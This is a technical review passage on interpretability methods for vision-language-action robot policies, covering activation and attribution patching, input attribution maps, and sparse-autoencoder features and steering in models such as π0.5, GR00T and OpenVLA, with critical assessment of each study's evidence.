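Matched pairs are easier to make for a VLA policy, because you can keep the pictures the same and change only the words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) does this with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the action expert attends to the vision-language part through shared attention in every layer. GR00T's action expert has 32 layers that alternate between attending to the vision-language part and to the movement itself, and it receives words only at every fourth layer.

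Wulff and Cangelosi sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. Each sample includes two camera views, the arm's state and the instruction. They changed the instruction in five ways, which would turn "put the mug on the left plate" into something like this:

| Change | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Synonym | put the cup on the left plate |
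| Broader term | put the drinking vessel on the left plate |
| Opposite direction | put the mug on the right plate |
| Absent objects | put the toaster on the left umbrella |
| Nothing | (an empty instruction) |

They applied the synonyms and broader terms to verbs as well as nouns. For the number to measure, they used the models' own training loss. With $A$ as the demonstrated movement, $\varepsilon$ as the noise and $v_\theta$ as the predicted velocity, it is

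$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

They then ran the model on the changed instruction, restored one layer's attention output to its value under the original instruction, and recorded how the loss changed. They estimated this change for every layer with attribution patching and checked some of the layers by direct patching.

This loss is a sensible choice because it exists for any flow-matching policy and needs no vocabulary. But it always compares the prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed to name the right-hand plate, a model that correctly predicts a movement to the right gets a worse loss, and so does one that is merely confused. As Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, the experiment shows where the instruction influences the predicted movement, not whether the model understands the instruction. The loss also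 scores single velocity predictions, whereas a real movement results from several, and the robot never acted on any of these predictions.

Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. These effects stood out at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. Across all the changes, effects in π0.5 were concentrated in the first few layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. In GR00T they were mostly in layers 0 to 10, in an alternating pattern that matches its alternating layers. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis because the two models also differ in other ways.

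Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T it had about the same effect as using a synonym, so asking for a toaster instead of a mug was hardly worse than asking for a cup. This may be because the LIBERO scenes are few and tightly constrained, so a policy trained on them can often infer the task from the image. π0.5 responded slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, and GR00T did the opposite.

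The direction of the effects is harder to interpret than their size. Under the paper's formula, restoring a layer that carries useful information should lower the loss and give a negative value. But Wulff and Cangelosi treat the negative values in some late layers as the ones that need explaining, and suggest that later layers compensate for damage. Taken literally, the positive values mean that the wrong instruction brought the prediction closer to the demonstration.

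They also measured how much each change rearranged the activations, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by checking whether the same pairs of samples are similar in both. Reversing a direction in GR00T had some of the largest causal effects but hardly changed the CKA score. They suggest that "left" and "right" lie close together in the model's representation, so a small change has a large effect. Alternatively, CKA may miss a large change because it subtracts the average activation before comparing. Adding the same vector to every sample, whatever its length, therefore leaves the score at exactly 1. If "left" and "right" differ mainly by one fixed vector, reversing them could change the activations a lot and the score very little.

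### When the gradient estimate fails

If $a_c$ is the activation under the original instruction and $a_x$ the activation under the changed one, attribution patching estimates the effect of restoring the original as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (a_c - a_x) \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{a = a_x}$$

Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with the results of direct patching. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. Excluding the reversed directions raised the π0.5 correlation only to 0.097. The rank correlation rose more, from 0.097 to 0.251, but was still not significant.

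The estimates were worst at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, where they had the wrong sign and were at least dozens of times too small in magnitude. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while direct patching gave roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Anyone who relied on the estimates would have dismissed some of the most important layers.

A toy calculation shows how a gradient can mislead when the measure is a squared error. Let the loss be $(a-1)^2$ and move $a$ from 0 to 1. The loss falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at 0 is −2, so the estimate for a move of length 1 is −2. The curve flattens out on the way to its minimum, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that. For a move of length $d$, the true change is always $d^2$ above the estimate:

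$$(a + d - 1)^2 - (a-1)^2 = \underbrace{2(a-1)\,d}_{\text{estimate}} + d^2$$

This is an illustration, not the paper's diagnosis. Squared error alone can't explain the π0.5 results, because it makes the true change higher than the estimate, and in the worst cases the true change was far lower.

A threshold inside the network would produce this pattern. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, a - 0.5)$ and the loss is the squared distance between that output and 0.5. At $a = 0$ the unit is off and small changes to $a$ do nothing, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect. But moving $a$ to 1 turns the unit on and lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect of this kind for the reversed directions, along with a general build-up of nonlinearity between the early layers and the output, but they tested neither explanation. Depth can't be the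 whole reason, because the estimate worked well in GR00T's 32 layers.

The failure also weakens some of their comparisons between the two models. They conclude that GR00T is more sensitive to the wording because its estimated effects are larger than π0.5's, but the estimates for π0.5 were systematically too small. The finding that π0.5's early layers matter is more reliable, since direct patching supports it.

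One remedy is to average the gradient over several points on the path from one activation to the other. Seth and colleagues recommend a method like this as the default for text models. In both toy examples, averaging over the whole path gives the exact answer. In real networks it helps but doesn't eliminate the error. In Żukowska and colleagues' image transformers, it clearly outperformed the single gradient but still fell far short of direct patching. Estimates can therefore be unreliable in image models as well as robot policies, and it is sensible to check a sample of components directly before trusting the rest, as Wulff and Cangelosi did.

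### Patching inside a rollout

The experiments so far patch a model while it produces one answer, video or movement. In a rollout, the edit also has to pass through the model's later predictions. WorldModelLens, the software by Challagundla and colleagues, supports such edits at a single time step or over a range of steps, but the paper reports no results from them.

The software's patching routine limits the recovered fraction to between 0 and 1, which obscures two outcomes that are likely in a rollout. A patch that pushes the predicted ball the wrong way scores 0, the same as one that does nothing, and a patch that overshoots scores 1, the same as a perfect recovery.

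An edit's effect is harder to interpret when it is measured many steps later. If each step of a rollout enlarges small differences by 20%, the difference made by an edit will have grown almost ninefold after 12 steps, even if the edit changed nothing relevant to the question. A large final effect is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed something relevant, unless a random edit of the same size at the same step has a smaller effect.

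Edits can still carry through a rollout in a controlled way. Liu and Chen's small collision model followed its new path for 12 steps after a single edit, and edits to GraphCast strengthened or weakened a hurricane over a ten-day forecast. But these researchers edited a direction or feature they had already chosen. They didn't use patching to find which components of the model carry the motion forward, which identifying a circuit would require. With a physical or simulated robot, the environment also changes the later inputs, and experiments that replay activations through whole episodes have to account for this.

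### How close these results come to a circuit

None of the four main studies here gives a full account of a circuit, though they fall short in different places:

| Study | Behaviour | What it located | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Recognising a class in a still image | Individual connections | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Answering questions about order in a video | Routes between groups of tokens | Partly |
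| Li, Wang and colleagues | The path of a generated ball | A group of attention heads | No |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | The instruction's influence on a movement | Layers of the action expert | No |

The most complete result, the circuit for "zebra", does not involve motion or action. Even that circuit shows only which connections are enough to get the right answer, not which carry information about stripes and which about the outline of a horse. Suppressing local attention in V-JEPA 2 gives about as much detail as the work on Wan, since it links a kind of attention to motion without identifying the individual heads.

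Research on text models has gone further. Wulff and Cangelosi point to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues mapped circuits in a commercial language model feature by feature. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its activations. For a single prompt, they could trace which features activate which others as the model produces its answer. Because people can label the features, they can read such a map as a series of steps. A map of π0.5 based on the work so far would have entries like "layer 1" instead of labeled features.

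The text maps are partial too, and each covers only one prompt. But even a partial map for a rolling ball would require features that people can label and that stay active from one frame to the next, and the SAEs trained on video so far don't reliably provide them.

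## Attribution: which pixels, words and sensor readings drove an action

Attribution scores a model's inputs, whereas patching and its gradient approximation, attribution patching, score components inside the model. If a robot arm knocks over a glass, an engineer wants to know which part of the camera image, which word of the instruction or which joint reading led to the movement. A heat map over the image can be wrong about this even when it looks convincing.

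### Four families of method

Attention weights take the least computation to obtain. Each action token in a transformer takes a weighted average over image patches and words, and a researcher can draw those weights as a map. The map shows where a layer took information from, but not whether that information changed the output. By a late layer, a patch's vector also contains information from many other patches, so a high weight on the top-left patch may have little to do with the pixels there. Attention rollout corrects for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

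Attention rollout needs square attention matrices, because the tokens that receive information in one layer have to supply it in the next. In many flow-matching policies, a few dozen movement tokens attend to a separate sequence of about a thousand image and text tokens, so the matrix is rectangular. The policy also computes a new matrix at every refinement step.

Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, or reference input. With a black baseline, a black gripper therefore scores zero, however much the policy depends on it. For video, a researcher could instead repeat the first frame as the baseline, which removes the motion but keeps the scene. Every pixel that never changes would then score zero.

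Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) points out that the existing rules for transformers assume that the attention matrix is square and that attention runs only once.

Masking hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. According to *PhaseWin* (2026), it is often more faithful than gradients but requires many runs of the model. It also needs something to fill the gap. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of such edits and the model was trained on inputs edited in the same way. Blurring a patch in a robot's view usually fails the second condition. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE come closer to meeting it than most models because they were trained with patches missing,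 so a researcher could leave patches out. A classifier or policy built on top of them may not have been trained that way.

### What to explain when the output is a movement

Gradients and relevance propagation, like patching, need a single number to explain, which a latent-prediction model doesn't provide. For a still-image model of this type, *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) used the squared length of the feature vector as that number. The map shows what makes the vector longer, which may not be what determines its meaning. *TuringPAI* (2026) applied integrated gradients to the planned path of a driving model with seven cameras. The maps tend to highlight key objects more than sky and buildings, but this comparison was made only by eye.

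Masking can compare whole movements instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blurred random sets of patches in π0.5's camera images, using 100 masks that each hid about 30% of the view. A patch's score is the average squared change in the action over the masks $K_i$ that hid it:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|K_i|} \sum_{k \in K_i} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a^*$ is the action for the unmasked images and $\hat{a}_k$ is the action under mask $k$. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise, so its action can change between runs even if nothing is masked. *ActGaze* (2026), which runs a similar test, therefore keeps the noise and the refinement time fixed. It also warns that another camera can supply the information a mask removes, which would make the masked region look unimportant.

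Zhang, Xu and colleagues then edited irrelevant parts of the scene and checked whether the map changed more when the action did. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their scores and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Tasks in which more of the top-scoring patches fell on irrelevant regions had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77. That correlation is the strongest across five cut-offs, and it pools tasks from the policy's fine-tuning with unfamiliar ones, so part of it may arise only because the policy does worse on unfamiliar tasks and its maps are messier there.

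The method took 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision. It can also mislead when several actions are equally good. If the arm could pass a cup on either side, hiding an irrelevant patch might change which side it takes and make that patch look decisive.

### Neighbouring frames share the credit

Suppose three consecutive frames show the same thing and a classifier needs only one of them. Hiding them one at a time doesn't change the output, so each scores zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a frame's contribution over every set of other frames. They would give each of the three frames a third of the credit, which is fairer, but a single frame elsewhere with half the group's importance would outrank each of the three.

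*MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) groups a video's frames before assigning credit. To form a group, it replaces a run of frames with copies of one of them, and extends the run until the classifier's confidence drops too far. It then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the groups. To remove a group, it replaces the group's frames with copies of a neighbouring frame. Black frames moved the classifiers' internal vectors 20 to 40% further from their original values than these copies did.

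To test the scores, Wijayasingha removed groups one by one from SSv2 clips and tracked the probability that a V-JEPA classifier gave its original answer. If the scores are right, the average probability should stay high when the least important groups are removed first and drop quickly when the most important are removed first. With groups removed in random order, the average probability was about 0.46.

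| Method | Least important first | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| Hiding one frame at a time | 0.471 | 0.439 |
| Shapley values for frames | 0.516 | 0.380 |
| Shapley values for groups | 0.550 | 0.340 |

Grad-CAM's ranking was no better than chance. Integrated gradients also did no better than chance on a different video classifier, scoring 0.690 and 0.688 for the two orders and 0.688 for a random order. The test removes whole groups, which favours the method that scores groups, but that can't explain why Shapley values for single frames also did much better than gradients.

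Freezing a frame removes motion but keeps the scene. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses this to separate motion from scene. The method optimises one mask over pixels, blurring those it leaves out, and another over frames, replacing each one it leaves out with the nearest kept frame. Both masks should keep as little as possible without changing the classifier's answer.

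For one of the two classifiers, the masks kept about 10% of the pixels and 25% of the frames in EPIC-Kitchens videos. Freezing the selected frames changed the predicted verb in 62% of clips, compared with about 20% for frames selected by adapted versions of two earlier methods. The results were weaker on SSv2, where actions depend more on motion. Keeping only the selected frames preserved the same classifier's prediction in 13% of clips.

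Larger masks did best on insertion, the test that starts from a degraded clip and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Vasu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a mask does better on this test just for being large, so they rely more on deletion, which removes the highest-scoring parts first.

Researchers can use the frame mask to look for shortcuts. For the verb "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 out of 8 frames while the classifier stayed about 90% confident, which suggests that a still picture of a sink may be enough for the classifier to recognise the verb. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. Even when the mask keeps no frames, their formula fills each position from a neighbouring frame, so some motion may survive.

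When a robot follows directions, the evidence for an action may lie in an earlier picture. For example, a robot told to pass the pool table and stop at the television may have last seen the television two views ago. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that an existing method's heat maps were 96.8% similar across different stages of the route. Their own method scores every pairing of a word with an image patch in past and current views, then gives more weight to past views that belong to the same part of the instruction. This lowered the similarity to 57.4%.

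Even random maps would differ between stages, so the masking test is more informative than comparing maps across stages. Yao and colleagues hid the highlighted regions, measured the drop in the chosen action's log-probability, and subtracted the average drop from random masks. Their method scored 0.320 on one benchmark, against 0.177 for Grad-CAM, but the two were nearly tied on another, at 0.285 and 0.278. Weighting past views by stage contributed only about 0.012 of the 0.320, so most of the advantage on that benchmark came from other parts of the method.

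Maps with scores concentrated on fewer frames aren't necessarily better either, because a wrong map can be just as concentrated. *READ* (2026), a method for video models built on state-space layers, concentrates its scores on fewer frames than the method it was compared with, and the paper measures faithfulness separately.

### GRAF-VLA step by step

Agrawal and colleagues designed GRAF-VLA for policies with a flow-matching action expert and tested it on one such policy, Evo-1. Evo-1 turns the images and instruction into 1,024 context tokens, adds a token for the robot's state, and refines a plan of 50 movements over 32 steps.

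The method begins by choosing a number to explain, the summed squared size of the action expert's outputs:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{31} \lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \rVert_2^2$$

$Z_t$ is the partly refined plan at step $t$, and $C$ is the context. Agrawal and colleagues block the gradient between refinement steps, so each step contributes separately and one backward pass covers all 32 steps.

In every attention head, they multiply the attention weights $A$ by the gradient $G$ of $\phi$ and set negative results to zero:

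$$\Gamma = \max(0,\; G \odot A)$$

The method combines the heads of layer $\ell$ into one matrix $E_\ell$ and gives the layer a weight $\alpha_\ell$ that depends on the size of the layer's gradients and favours later layers.

In the vision-language part, attention is square, so relevance can pass from layer to layer. It starts with each token relevant only to itself, $R^{(0)} = I$:

$$R^{(\ell)} = R^{(\ell-1)} + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)\, R^{(\ell-1)}$$

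Averaging the rows of the final matrix, without its diagonal, gives one score per context token.

The action expert's attention matrices are rectangular, so they can't be chained across layers in this way. The method instead adds up the layers' weighted relevance at each refinement step, rescales the sum, and averages the results over the 32 steps. Averaging hides any difference between early and late steps. That difference could matter, because the video generator Wan determines a ball's path in its first five steps.

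Next they standardise the two sets of scores, $r_{VL}$ and $r_{act}$, and mix them:

$$r = \beta\, \tilde{r}_{VL} + (1 - \beta)\, \tilde{r}_{act}$$

The robot's state bypasses the vision-language part, so the method calculates its relevance separately. It multiplies the value of each of up to eight readings, such as the gripper's position, by the gradient of $\phi$, again excluding negative results. It then scales these products by the state token's relevance in the action expert's attention.

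Agrawal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so the final map comes mostly from the vision-language part, although they built the method because of the action expert's unusual attention. They also tried $\beta = 1$, which leaves out the action expert's attention, but they don't report how it scored, so it is unclear how much that attention adds.

### What the squared size leaves out

If $a_j$ are the numbers that make up a movement, the gradient of its squared size with respect to an input $x$ is

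$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \sum_j a_j^2 = 2 \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

Each part of the movement counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the arm moves 10 cm forward and 0.5 cm to the left, and the leftward correction decides whether it grasps the mug. A patch that changes the forward part by a millimetre still gets 20 times the credit of one that changes the leftward part by a millimetre. If the output is zero, every gradient is also zero, so the map can't show why a robot stays still.

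Setting negative results to zero adds to the problem. Attention to a person's hand might shorten the movement, which lowers $\phi$ and gives a negative gradient. The hand then scores zero in that head, even if it is the reason the arm slowed down. If the action expert outputs a velocity, as flow-matching models normally do, the starting noise also influences which parts count most.

Comparing two possible movements would be closer to the logit difference in text models. A researcher could take the planned movement and a plausible alternative, such as reaching for the other mug, and find which inputs push the output towards one and away from the other. Agrawal and colleagues don't compare their target with any alternative.

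### Hiding patches while the robot acts

Their evaluation is stronger than their choice of target. At each new observation, they recompute the map, hide either the top-scoring patches or all the others, and let the simulated robot act on what remains visible. If the map is good, success should be low when the top patches are hidden and high when only they remain. They compare GRAF-VLA with random patches and with AGVP, which averages raw attention over early layers. The table gives success rates in percent over the 50 tasks of Meta-World MT50 and the four task suites of LIBERO.

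| Test | Random | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, hide 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, keep 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| Meta-World, keep 90% | 63.4 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIBERO, hide 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, hide 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, keep 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, keep 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |

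GRAF-VLA clearly wins on Meta-World until nearly all patches are hidden or kept. On LIBERO, plain attention does better when the test hides or keeps only a few patches, but GRAF-VLA is ahead when 70% remain. Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA on this kind of test, with different random seeds, and left AGVP at its published settings, which may account for some of the lead on Meta-World.

On LIBERO, the policy still succeeds 80.5% of the time with a random 30% of patches hidden, so missing input alone doesn't explain why it collapses when either method chooses the patches. A stricter control would hide a connected region of the same shape, since scattered random patches can leave part of every object visible.

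The result also depends on whether the robot carries out its actions. In a second test, Agrawal and colleagues measured how far masking moved the planned action at a single step, without carrying it out. AGVP did slightly better on Meta-World, with a distance of 15.12 against 14.75 when the top 20% of patches were hidden. But this distance counts every change equally, whether or not it matters for the task, while a full episode shows whether the robot can still complete the task, such as closing the faucet.

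A heat map alone offers no such check, because a viewer can find a reason for almost anything it highlights. When Evo-1 had to put a bowl on a plate, GRAF-VLA's map first highlighted a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle might be an obstacle, which is possible, but highlighting the bowl would have looked just as sensible. The maps also highlight empty image corners, which the researchers attribute to vision transformers storing information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If so, the map correctly marks a token the model uses, but the pixels at that spot are irrelevant.

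Masking can also reveal differences that attention maps miss. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the image patches π0.5 and OpenVLA attended to most overlapped with the robot and task objects to a similar degree (0.22 and 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match). But hiding the target object lowered π0.5's success the most, by 76 points on average. For OpenVLA, hiding the whole robot lowered success by 69 points, and hiding the object lowered it by 48. Hiding the background also lowered average success in every model they tested, so the policies depend partly on the layout of the scene.

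### Do correct actions go with attention to the named landmark?

Sun, Xing and colleagues ran the largest test of attribution in this area for *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026). They collected 7,228 moments from navigation benchmarks in which the instruction names one object, such as a black chair, and marked that object in the current view and any earlier views showing it. They made attention, gradient and combined maps for eight released models, separately for current views, earlier views and both together.

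A map counted as locating the landmark if the landmark's outline contained more of the map's total score than the same outline would in at least about 95% of the positions it could be moved to. The maps did so in 11 to 65% of cases, depending on the model and method, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. However, a chair may score higher than a bare wall regardless of the instruction.

Whether an attribution map located the landmark was almost unrelated to whether the model chose an acceptable action. Of 60 combinations of model, map and view, only two showed a statistically supported positive link, both in StreamVLN's gradient maps, and the larger was a difference of 4.6 percentage points. Results also differed between methods. In OmniVLA, attention maps located the landmark 51.7% of the time and gradient maps 13.8%.

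Sun and colleagues also painted over the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the frame, and compared the effect with painting over a region of the same shape elsewhere. Painting over whole frames changed the output in all 23 configurations they tested, but in only six did covering the landmark have a larger effect than covering the matched region. The other 17 don't necessarily ignore landmarks. The edit can leave the landmark's outline visible, the matched region may contain a useful cue such as a doorway, and going straight down a corridor may not require any landmark.

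The last comparison is the most direct test of the maps. If they are faithful, painting over the landmark should have the largest effect when the model's map highlights it most. The correlations were all positive but weak, ranging from 0.016 to 0.182 with a median of 0.047. Noise probably lowers them, since each measurement depends on a single matched region. For some models with continuous outputs, the gradient's target was also the output multiplied by a fixed copy of itself. This target's gradient is half that of the output's squared size, so it has the same bias towards large movements as GRAF-VLA.

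These weak correlations are compatible with the results on Evo-1, because the two studies tested different things. Agrawal and colleagues hid a tenth or more of the picture and counted failed tasks, while Sun and colleagues examined one object and one decision. Attribution maps can apparently identify the broad part of the view that a policy needs, but they are poor evidence that the policy used a particular object.

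## Sparse features and steering in robot policies

Text interpretability tools suit VLA policies better than they suit video encoders, because many VLA policies contain a language model. OpenVLA is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and π0.5 contains PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model. Part of the network therefore still has a vocabulary, so researchers can try to read its neurons as words.

### How far the vocabulary reaches

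A feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum. Each neuron $i$ has an activation $f_i(x)$, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector $w_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Multiplying $w_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the top tokens are "slow", "slowest" and "calm", the neuron may be related to slowness. This method needs no training data, which is useful in robotics, where recordings are scarce.

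The method fits OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a policy from Physical Intelligence, most directly. Their developers reassigned some rarely used tokens to movements, so words and movements share one output vocabulary. In π0.5, the vocabulary belongs to PaliGemma, while a separate action expert produces the movements as a list of continuous numbers. The expert's vectors have 1,024 numbers and PaliGemma's have 2,048, so the vocabulary matrix doesn't fit the expert's vectors. A researcher can still edit PaliGemma, but the edit affects the arm only through the expert's attention.

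### Clamping neurons that stand for words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, first checked whether neurons still responded to related words after robot training. They sampled ten neurons per layer from PaliGemma and from a π0 policy built on it, and counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Patterns were similarly common in both models, and one neuron late in the policy still had "strong", "tough" and "toughness" among its top tokens.

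This doesn't show that the policy uses the words, since training may barely change a neuron that doesn't affect the movements. To test whether the policy uses them, Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons with related top tokens and clamped their activations to a fixed value while the policy ran.

In simulations of ten long LIBERO tasks, the gripper moved 27.73% further on average when OpenVLA's "fast" neurons were clamped than when its "slow" ones were. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised effect sizes ran from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one setting had a negligible or slightly reversed effect. The experiment compares only these two groups with each other, so it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down. It also doesn't include random neurons as a control.

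Clamping "up" neurons in the first half of the network moved the gripper by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for those in the second half. The paper reports this displacement along the y axis, but height is normally the z axis in LIBERO's simulator, so it isn't certain that the arm went up.

The tests on a physical UR5 arm have better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with low, medium and high lifts. They fine-tuned another on 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The written instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then clamped six neurons at a time and recorded ten episodes per condition.

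Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and clamping the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Clamping the "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons or six random neurons made little difference. Adding words to the instruction had less effect than clamping.

This is evidence of control, though only in one direction for each quantity. The whole evaluation used the same six random neurons, and "slow safe place seal on blue plate" is an awkward instruction that may lead the test to underestimate the effect of rewording. In the speed test, the robot followed the unsteered policy throughout while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done at the same moment. Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, also at Berkeley, repeated the method on OpenVLA and confirmed that it changes behaviour, but found that it transferred inconsistently.

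### Reusing a text dictionary

The usual reason for using an SAE instead of single neurons is that one neuron can mix several concepts. In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) used a policy called Magma, which contains the language model Llama 3 8B. They applied an existing SAE for Llama 3 8B at layer 25 rather than training a new one.

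They collected pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, and averaged the differences between their SAE codes. Adding a multiple of that average while the policy ran kept the gripper open longer in a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate. Feature 4909 had the largest difference, but steering with it also activated many other features.

The study covers one task and one binary behaviour, and does not compare against a random direction. The edit also replaced the original activation with the text SAE's reconstruction, which discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. Khan and colleagues report no run with the unedited reconstruction, so part of the change could come from the lost information.

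### General features and memorised episodes

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on the policies' own activations. For π0.5 they used 1,693 episodes from LIBERO and 2,000 from DROID, a dataset of real robot arms recorded in many places. At each time step they averaged all the token vectors into one, which saves storage but makes it harder to tell which patch or word a feature belongs to. They also trained SAEs on OpenVLA.

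By their own judgement, 95 of 120 sampled features were interpretable. But an interpretable feature may respond to only one scene that the policy has memorised, so they described each feature with four numbers:

- $o$, how many times it switches on per episode
- $c$, the share of episodes in which it is ever active
- $a$, its average peak activation
- $r$, how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode

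A feature for grasping should switch on briefly in many episodes, while one for a memorised scene should stay on through a few. Swann and colleagues labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO, it is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Three invented features, each with a peak activation of 1, show how it behaves:

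| When the feature is active | $o$ | $c$ | $r$ | $P$(general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly, twice in every episode | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| For most of the episode, in 2% of episodes | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Throughout every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

The classifier would label the last of these as memorised, even though a feature that is active in every episode can't be specific to one. In cross-validation, it classified all 30 labelled features correctly. This is weak support for the classifier, because the labelling criteria included the same statistics it uses and the researchers left out ambiguous features.

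By this measure, 97% of features were memorised in the π0.5 trained on LIBERO, 89% in the one trained on DROID, and over 99% in OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues conclude that more diverse data produces more general features. Their conclusion is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for DROID, which could explain part of the difference.

Some of the general features were easy to interpret. Feature 1129 activated at each grasp and each placement, so it activated twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 128 was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and feature 1902 was active while the arm carried an object to its destination.

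They then steered π0.5 in simulation by adding one feature's decoder vector to every token from the tenth time step onwards. With feature 128, the robot approached the object in all three tasks but hovered above it instead of picking it up. With feature 1902, it skipped the grasp in all three tasks and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way. Disruption to the policy could explain the hovering, but it less easily explains why the robot went to the right destination without the object.

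Both features were hand-picked, and the evidence is mostly videos and plotted paths. Swann and colleagues report no success counts and no comparison with random directions. They also found that many features with clean activation patterns had little or no predictable effect when used for steering.

### Features tied to events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from the robot's movements instead of from the features. They reduced the gripper's path to the fewest points that still follow it closely when joined by straight lines. Within each task, they grouped these points by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode to identify events such as a grasp or a release.

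The method then scored each SAE feature by how well its activation around an event matched a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Nobody has to label thousands of features, and the events don't depend on the SAE. However, the method misses anything that doesn't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

Before editing any feature, Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot act in LIBERO. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

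| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Unmodified | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | 5 | 98.7 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| π0.5, action expert | 11 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

When an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations in OpenVLA's middle layer, the robot couldn't complete any task, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. Jin and colleagues think that small reconstruction errors move OpenVLA's action tokens into the wrong bins and build up until the robot stalls. The variance figure may also be misleading. Only 3% of the SAE's features were ever active, so a few very large components could account for most of the variance, and the policy may depend on the small remainder. This result makes the lack of a reconstruction control in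 Khan and colleagues' study more serious.

Their own edits avoid this problem. If $z$ is the SAE code and $z'$ is the same code with some features scaled up or down, they add only the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

In OpenVLA, editing single features that matched events lowered success and had a stronger effect than editing features chosen at random or for their high average activation. In π0.5, editing one PaliGemma feature had little effect, but the action expert collapsed when almost any selection of high-scoring features was edited, whether or not they matched events. These failures show that the features matter to the policy, but they don't show what the features do.

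Swann and colleagues did change π0.5's behaviour with single PaliGemma features. Their result probably differs from Jin and colleagues' because of the size of the edit. Swann and colleagues added a fixed vector at every step, whereas Jin and colleagues scaled their edit to the feature's current activation, so it did nothing when the feature was off.

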